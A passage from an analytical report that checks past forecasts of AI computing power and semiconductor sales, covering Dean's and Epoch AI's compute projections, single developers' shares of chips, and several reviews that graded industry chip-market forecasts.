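| March 2025 | 10 | 9.6 |
| End of 2025 | 18 | about 20 |
| End of 2026 | 40 | about 53 if sales grow 2.5-fold |
| End of 2027 | 100 | about 135 if sales grow 2.5-fold again |

Dean's first two figures are estimates of past computing power, and they look too high, mainly because they seem to overstate Google's supply. Dean and Epoch AI nearly agree on Nvidia's 2023 shipments, at 1.2 million and 1.1 million H100-equivalents. But Dean assumed that other companies, chiefly Google, supplied another 0.8 million, while Epoch AI's figure for Google is 0.2 million. Dean also counted chips from before 2022. The two estimates had almost converged by March 2025, so these differences hardly affected the forecast.

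The forecast for the end of 2025 was about 10% too low, which is close to the error in the data. Sales during the year exceeded Dean's 11 million by a wider margin, apparently because of the allowance for manufacturing difficulty. Without that allowance, Dean would have forecast 2.7-fold growth (2 × 1.35), exactly what Epoch AI estimated for 2025. TSMC's average packaging capacity also roughly doubled that year. The exact match with Epoch AI's estimate is partly luck, since neither the speed of the average chip nor the yield is known precisely.

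If sales grow 2.5-fold again in 2026, they will reach about 33 million H100-equivalents, compared with Dean's 25 million. Shipments of Google's chips are growing at that pace. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 0.8 million for all of Google's chips a year earlier. But Epoch AI also sees weak signs that total growth is slowing. These may only reflect a pause between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July.

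Dean was wrong to conclude that processor wafers were very unlikely to limit production of AI accelerators before 2027. Accelerators used at most 3% of TSMC's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre capacity in 2023, so Dean calculated that they would need no more than about 40% by 2027, even if their production doubled every year. This calculation combined capacity for the two processes. In 2026 the main designers moved to 3-nanometre wafers at the same time, and those ran short while older lines still had other customers.

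That error has not yet made the forecast too high. Dean expected wafer supply to slow the growth in chip production to 1.25-fold a year after 2027. If that slowdown came a year early and chips improved 1.35-fold, sales would grow 1.69-fold in 2027, from 33 million to about 55 million, and the total at the end of the year would be about 108 million. The total would fall short of 100 million only if sales grew by less than about 44% in 2027.

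A rival forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028* (2025), looks much too low at 64.8 million H100-equivalents. If the stock is about 53 million at the end of 2026, companies would have to sell only about 12 million in 2027, fewer than in 2025. Only three people contributed to the estimate. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which runs to 2031, draws heavily on Dean's figures, so any agreement between the two is not independent support.

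Dean underestimated spending by more than computing power. Dean expected companies to spend $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but in May 2026 Epoch AI expected spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. That is up to two-thirds more money than Dean forecast, for about a third more computing power. Some of the money pays for buildings that will open later, and higher memory prices probably explain part of the rest.

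### Epoch AI's projection for 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI asked in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* whether developers could continue to quadruple the number of arithmetic operations in their largest training runs each year. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the trend leads to 2 × 10²⁹ by 2030. The International AI Safety Report 2026 still relies on the study.

A run of that size would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, each doing about 10²² operations over around 145 days at 40% of peak speed. Epoch AI assumed that one developer could get at most about 20% of world production, so the industry would have to make about 100 million H100-equivalents.

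It then estimated how many chips the industry could make:

1. **Packaging and memory.** TSMC's packaging capacity had been growing by 30% to 100% a year. Forecasts for HBM ranged from 45% to 60%.
2. **Demand.** TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow by 50% a year, which Epoch AI converted to about 35% more chips after allowing for price rises. AMD's forecast implied about 60%.
3. **Processor wafers.** Epoch AI assumed that the industry made 100,000 to 330,000 advanced wafers a month and would expand by 5% to 20% a year. That adds up to between 10 million and 37 million wafers by 2030, of which about 20% would go to data-centre GPUs.
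4. **One developer's share.** A single developer would hold 10% to 40% of the chips and use about 80% of them for training.

From the first two steps, Epoch AI estimated that production of GPU dies would grow by 30% to 100% a year. Over six years, the lower rate multiplies production by about 5 and the higher rate by 64, which largely explains the wide range in the final estimate. In the median estimate, one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for training, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. A training run on 100 million would be 4.5 times as large as the trend requires.

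The study therefore uses the figure of 100 million chips in two ways. The first is the world production that the trend requires, and Dean expected the world's stock to reach 100 million by the end of 2027. The second is the number of chips that one developer could devote to training. If that developer held 20% of the world's chips and used 80% of them for training, the world's stock would have to be about 625 million.

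To get there from 20 million at the end of 2025, the stock has to grow 2.0-fold a year if the deadline is the end of 2030, or 2.4-fold if it is the beginning. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so growth could slow somewhat and still produce the median result. TSMC's packaging capacity has also grown faster than Epoch AI's central assumptions.

The assumption most likely to prove wrong is that GPUs will use only 20% of advanced wafers, or 2.0 million to 7.4 million wafers by 2030. The four largest American chip designers used about 400,000 in 2025, roughly double the year before. If their use keeps doubling, they will pass the upper figure early in 2029. Epoch AI thought it plausible that GPUs would dominate TSMC's most advanced lines but left this out of its main estimate. By 2026, AI chips were already using more than half of TSMC's 3-nanometre output.

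This mistake could make the projection either too low or too high. AI companies can outbid phone makers for wafers, so they could take more than 20%. Epoch AI calculated that if TSMC devoted all its capacity at 5 nanometres and below to GPUs, the largest possible training run would be about ten times as big. But once AI companies have taken most of the wafers, their computing power can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories and designers improve their chips.

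Epoch AI compared chips with three other possible limits. "Latency" in the table is the time a model's successive calculations take, which adding more chips alone cannot shorten.

| Limit | Largest training run in 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
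| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that power would probably become the limit first and chips second. Data could be a tighter limit than chips in the worst case, but the range of estimates for data is too wide for its place in the ranking to mean much. Nobody can check the ranking until 2030, and the evidence so far is mixed. Microsoft had chips it could not power in late 2025, while TSMC's customers were short of wafers in 2026.

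Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, still finds it feasible for computing power to grow on trend until 2030. It lists shortages of chips or energy, a loss of investor confidence and tight regulation among the most credible reasons growth might slow. Epoch AI's article *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to prepare. Developers once rented a few chips, but now they need new data centres and, eventually, new chip factories. Investors can also increase spending in steps and stop if a model disappoints, and each step takes longer than the last.

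### One company's share

The growth factor of a single developer's computing power is the growth factor of world supply multiplied by that of the developer's share. A company that starts with a small share can therefore grow faster than supply by taking a larger one.

The leading AI company had about 500,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025. Dean expected the largest two or three companies to have 15 to 20 million each by the end of 2027, or 15% to 20% of the world's total per company. Dean forecast that world supply would grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share 1.5-fold a year, so that company's computing power would grow 3.4-fold a year.

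OpenAI has slightly outpaced that forecast. Dean estimated that it had 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. Growth of 3.4 times would have brought that to about 1.6 million a year later. Based on the electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed, Epoch AI estimated about 1.7 million, or 10% to 15% of the chips in operation. The share is higher if chips take longer to install, because fewer would then be working in the rest of the world.

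OpenAI's plans are also consistent with Dean's illustration, which gave the company 20 million H100-equivalents in 2027. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts that year, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. It had about 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt in 2025, and that ratio rose by about a third each year because its computing power quadrupled annually while its power capacity tripled. If that trend continues and "low double-digit" means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI would have about 19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. It still has to find the sites, electricity and chips.

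Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest single data centre has also doubled faster than chip supply, every seven months since August 2024, compared with nine months for the total computing power that chip companies sell each quarter. The largest site in June 2025 had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.4% of all the chips sold by then, so companies could build much larger ones without waiting for supply to grow.

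Training runs can grow faster than the supply of computing power. Epoch AI found that runs had been getting about 20% longer each year. If supply grows 2.5-fold a year, and each year a developer's share of it grows by a third and its runs last 20% longer, then the developer's largest run grows fourfold a year (2.5 × 1.33 × 1.2), which matches the trend. Supply accounts for less than two-thirds of this growth.

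The size of a developer's largest training run depends as much on the share of its computing power used for training as on how many chips it has. Epoch AI assumed 80% in 2024. Dean expected the leading company to use about 20% on training runs in 2027, because it would need more for experiments and for generating training data. With 20 million H100-equivalents, the first assumption leaves 16 million for training and the second 4 million, so forecasters who agree on the supply of chips could still differ fourfold on the size of the largest run.

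Leading AI developers cannot make up for slow supply indefinitely by taking a larger share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, recommending posts and advertisements, and many other uses. In Epoch AI's example, two companies with a combined share of 20% grow a third faster than the world as a whole, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

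A single company could reach the limit sooner. If OpenAI starts with 12.5% of the world's stock of computing power, and its own stock keeps growing fourfold a year while the world's grows 2.6-fold, it would reach 40% in about 2.7 years, around the autumn of 2028. Epoch AI thought 40% was the most one developer might hold. Anthropic, which is competing for the same chips, spent nearly $10 billion on computing power in the third quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing power has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

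Once the leading developers hold most of the chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the chip supply. Epoch AI calculated that sustaining fourfold growth after that would require the industry's investment to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers that possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, the largest developers' computing power would still increase, but more slowly than it has since 2023.

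## Reviews that graded many chip forecasts at once

A forecast that misses by a factor of three attracts more attention than one that comes close, so striking cases may make forecasters look worse than they are. Several analysts have graded many chip forecasts together, which gives a better idea of how often forecasts miss and whether they tend to be too high or too low. Most of these analysts also sell forecasts or advice.

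### Forecasts from 2023 and 2024

Bajarin, an analyst at the research firm Creative Strategies, published a wide-ranging review of chip forecasts in July 2026. Many of the forecasts came from other firms, which he does not name. He also does not say how many forecasts he looked at or how he chose the ones he discusses, so readers cannot work out what share were right.

Bajarin separates outcomes from newer forecasts. He also uses run rates, such as one quarter's revenue compared with an old full-year forecast.

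| Forecast | Made in | Forecast ($ billion) | Compared with ($ billion) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory sales in 2024 | Late 2023 | about 130 | 165 | Outcome |
| All chip sales in 2024 | January 2024 | 645 | 630.5 | Outcome |
| All chip sales in 2025 | January 2024 | 718 | 795.6 | Outcome |
| AI computing chips in 2027 | June 2023 | 125 | 75.2 in one quarter, from Nvidia alone | Run rate |
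| AI computing chips in 2027 | June 2023 | 125 | 720 or 770 | Newer forecast |
| AI network switches in 2027 | June 2023 | 8.5 | 15.2 | Newer forecast |
| Data-centre investment in 2027 | May 2024 | 500 | 1,180, from seven companies | Newer forecast |

The errors are modest when the forecasts are compared with outcomes. The forecast of all chip sales was 2.3% too high for 2024 and 9.8% too low for 2025. (Bajarin gives 10.8% for 2025 because he divides by the forecast, though he divides by the outcome for 2024.) The memory forecast was about a fifth too low. The largest gaps all come from newer forecasts, which also look further ahead.

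The 2023 forecast for AI computing chips was too low, whichever of Bajarin's two current figures is right. It assumed growth of about 31% a year from $43 billion in 2023. Gartner (2026) put revenue from AI processors above $200 billion in 2025, so the market passed the level forecast for 2027 two years early, unless the two firms define it very differently. Another forecast, from March 2023, assumed that developers would build 40 to 60 large models in the next one to two years, adding $10–15 billion to the GPU market. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by more than $32 billion in its next fiscal year alone. Bajarin thinks the forecasts were low because forecasters counted the chips needed to train models but missed how many more would be needed to run them.

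Newer forecasts are an unreliable standard for judging older ones, as Bajarin's own forecasts show. In Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, published around the end of 2025, he expected global chip revenue to exceed $1 trillion by the end of the decade. By July 2026 his forecast for 2030 was $3.49 trillion. Chip sales for 2026 had passed $1 trillion by August, according to EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026).

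### How a total can be nearly right when its parts are wrong

In a forecast of total sales, an overestimate of one part can hide an underestimate of another. The 2024 forecast by World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an organisation of chip companies that pools their sales figures, is an example. In November 2023 WSTS (2023) expected chip sales to grow 13.1% from $520 billion. It expected 44.8% growth in memory and 6.5% in everything else, according to EIS's *SI predicts 2024 growth of 18%* (2024).

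| | Forecast for 2024 ($ billion) | Outcome ($ billion) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 130 | 165 | 21% too low |
| All other chips | 458 | 465 | 2% too low |
| Total | 588 | 630.5 | 7% too low |

The forecast of 6.5% growth for all other chips looks excellent only if Nvidia is included. Bill Jewell, who runs the consulting firm Semiconductor Intelligence, calculated that sales outside the memory companies grew 6.8% in 2024 but fell 10.5% without Nvidia, according to *Fearless Chip & System Forecasts For 2025* (LaPedus, 2025). Nvidia's chip sales had risen from $49.6 billion to $115.6 billion, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report March 2025* (2025). A car-chip maker that planned for 6.5% growth would have overestimated its market, and an accelerator designer would have underestimated its own. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider's Strategic Forecast for 2025*, wrote that the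 disappointments offsetting AI included a weak recovery in phones, poor results for car chips, and PCs with built-in AI features that failed to sell.

Something similar happened in 2025. In October 2024, Gartner (2024) forecast that chip sales would total $717 billion in 2025 and that GPU revenue would grow 27%. Gartner's first count of total sales was $793 billion, so the forecast was 9.6% too low. By August 2026, Gartner (2026) had raised that count to $809 billion, which increases the error to 11.4%. Nvidia's revenue grew 65%, more than twice the rate forecast for GPU revenue.

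Two forecasts of 2026 chip sales nearly agree on the total but differ widely on memory. Bajarin's July model put total sales at $1.79 trillion, and on 1 December WSTS forecast $1.803 trillion, according to IT之家's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元，2027年冲击2.6万亿美元* (2026). Bajarin expected memory to account for $550–570 billion, while WSTS expects $1.02 trillion. Bajarin may count more AI hardware as chips, which would make the similar totals partly a coincidence.

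Revenue also depends on price, so a forecaster could be right about how many chips factories would make and still be badly wrong about revenue. Bajarin admits that his firm fully modelled factory output but missed how far prices would rise. He now expects the number of chips sold to grow by only 25–30% between 2025 and 2028, while the average price rises from about $0.75 to more than $2.10.

### Yearly forecasts of chip sales

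Semiconductor Intelligence has for years graded forecasts of total chip sales under a fixed rule. It considers public forecasts made from late in the previous year until WSTS releases its January figures in early March, and awards a virtual prize to the closest. A fixed rule is the best defence against picking only the striking cases, but the firm enters its own contest and shared the prize for 2020.

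| Year | Growth forecast | Closest forecast | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0% to 10% | 6% and 7% | 6.5% |
| 2021 | mostly 8% to 14% | 18% | 26.2% |
| 2022 | mostly above 10% | 6% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | −22% to −3.6% | −6% | −8.2% |
| 2024 | "below 5%" to "above 20%" | 18% or "above 20%" | 19.7% |
| 2025 | 6% to 15% | 15% | 26.2% |

Forecasters did worst in the years that mattered most. Even the winning forecasts were too low, by 8 percentage points for 2021 (EIS, *Future Horizons wins SI best 2021 forecast award*, 2022) and 11 for 2025 (Manners, *Semiconductor Intelligence forecasts 30% semi growth this year*, 2026). Most forecasts for 2022 were too high because they missed the downturn. Forecasters did well for 2020 partly by luck. Jewell (2021), in *Semiconductors up 6.5% in 2020, >10% in 2021?*, recalled that they had not allowed for the pandemic, cut their forecasts drastically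 in April, and would have been more accurate if they had left them unchanged.

The prize has usually gone to someone new, which suggests that temperament and luck matter as much as skill. The consultancy Objective Analysis won for 2022 with a gloomy forecast (Jewell, 2023, *Bleak Year for Semiconductors*). It then forecast a 19% fall for 2023, more than twice the actual fall, and growth "below 5%" for 2024. Future Horizons, which Jewell calls "eternally optimistic", won for 2021. It cut its 2024 growth forecast from 16% to 4.9% in May and later raised it to 15% (Clarke, 2024, *Analyst Penn flips chip market forecast back up, remains cautious*).

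The forecasts of 2026 sales growth that Manners collected in February ranged from 9.5% to 30%. All of them are already too low. In December, WSTS forecast growth of 126.6%, up from the 26.3% it had forecast a year earlier.

Steinmeister and Pauly (2025) wrote in *Human vs. Machines* that, as far as they knew, nobody had openly and systematically evaluated forecasts of the chip market. They compared WSTS's forecasts for 110 product categories between January 2018 and August 2023 with those of standard statistical models that used only past sales.

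Industry experts agree on WSTS's main forecasts at meetings each May and November. These forecasts beat every model, and the best model's average percentage error was 9% larger. WSTS updates the forecasts by formula in February and August, and a simple model's mean squared error (which penalises large misses heavily) was 66% lower than that of these updates. The models improved further when Steinmeister and Pauly gave them data for the first month of the quarter being forecast, which the experts probably have.

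The experts' advantage is evidence that inside information about orders and customers helps, but Steinmeister and Pauly tested forecasts only one quarter ahead, while chipmakers have to plan factories years ahead. The study's data also end before most of the AI boom.

### Seven forecasts from late 2025

Cortex Advisory (2026), a research firm, graded semiconductor forecasts from the second half of 2025 six months later. It included only the seven that gave a number and a date. It judged five right and one still open. The one it judged wrong was Goldman Sachs's forecast that HBM prices would fall.

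Cortex Advisory's summary describes only some of the five successes, and its grading was generous. It counted as right a forecast that TSMC's 2026 investment would approach $50 billion, although even TSMC's first budget was higher. It also counted TrendForce's forecast of a "structural super-cycle" in memory as a success, but that forecast has no number and cannot be confirmed in six months. TrendForce's numerical forecasts of quarterly prices, from the same months, were far too low.

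Its evidence against Goldman is also weaker than it looks, because Goldman's forecast was about HBM, while the 81% rise in DRAM revenue and SK Hynix's 72% operating margin in the first quarter of 2026 came in large part from conventional memory.

Six settled forecasts are too few to measure skill. Someone tossing a coin for each would get at least five right about 11% of the time. Most of the forecasts also depended on AI demand staying strong, so they would mostly have been right or wrong together.

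Cortex Advisory concludes that the industry's errors "pointed the same way", towards too much caution. A single wrong forecast can't show a pattern, although the low figure for TSMC's investment fits the claim. Bajarin similarly ends by asking whether forecasters are still not optimistic enough. Both were writing during a boom. A review in early 2023 would have found most forecasts for the previous year too high, and might have recommended more pessimism just before demand for accelerators took off.

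### Bain's warning of a shortage

The consultancy Bain (2024) warned that AI could cause the next chip shortage. It reasoned that a rise in demand of about 20% or more would very likely upset the balance of supply and demand, and described two ways AI could push demand past that threshold by 2026.

| Bain's scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| Data-centre demand for GPUs doubles by 2026 | Met early: sales of AI computing power rose about 2.5-fold in 2025 alone |
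| Makers of CoWoS packaging almost triple capacity by 2026 | TSMC's capacity is on course to grow about sevenfold from the end of 2023, or 2.7-fold from the end of 2024 |
| PC sales grow 31% from 2023 to 2026 | Not met |
| Phone sales grow 15% from 2023 to 2026 | Not met: sales are heading for a fall of roughly 10% |

Bain did not give a starting date for its packaging figure, so it is impossible to tell how accurate the figure was. Read literally, the GPU scenario covered the generation of chips then on sale, which customers have since replaced with newer ones. But overall GPU demand far exceeded the scenario.

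Bain correctly warned of a shortage and named two of its main locations, HBM and advanced packaging, among the largest risks. It was wrong about phones and PCs. Bain expected AI features to persuade people to replace their devices early, and thought the extra processors would force the most advanced factories to raise output by 25–35%. Those factories did run short of capacity, but demand for accelerators was the cause, and the memory shortage reduced phone sales.

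Chip sales grew by 26.2% in both 2021 and 2025, and both years had shortages, which fits Bain's 20% rule. But the test is partly circular, because shortages raise prices and therefore sales. Bain also wrote about what could happen and gave no probability, so a 2026 without a shortage would not have proved it wrong.

Bain advised chip buyers to sign long-term purchase agreements. Consultants sell that kind of advice, but it was sound for memory buyers, because those without such contracts struggled to get supplies in 2026.

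### What forecasters gain

The most widely cited forecast comes from WSTS, which asks its members, companies that sell chips, how they expect the market to develop over the next four years and combines their answers statistically. Its forecast of 8.8% growth for 2022 was too high, but its forecasts for 2024, 2025 and 2026 were too low. Caution explains the low forecasts better than an attempt to talk up demand, which would usually make forecasts too high. Bajarin told Tom's Hardware that chipmakers remember past gluts and fear building capacity they cannot use.

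Stacy Rasgon of the broker Bernstein gave a simpler explanation in the same article, which is that chipmakers are too far from the final customer to know what demand is. Rasgon said their managers' visibility of demand was "precisely zero". That is an exaggeration, given TSMC's checks on data centres and the record of WSTS's experts, but both advantages are strongest over short periods.

Research firms have a different interest, because a dramatic miss by others helps them sell their next forecast. Bajarin's review directs readers from several of the old misses to newer reports by his own firm, and Cortex Advisory adapted its grading from a longer report that it publishes. This is a reason to trust the outcomes in such reviews more than the selection of forecasts.

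Banks and brokers earn fees when clients trade, whether they buy or sell, so they gain more from forecasts that differ from the consensus than from constant optimism. Both banks that forecast HBM gluts moved SK Hynix's shares sharply, though the gluts never came.
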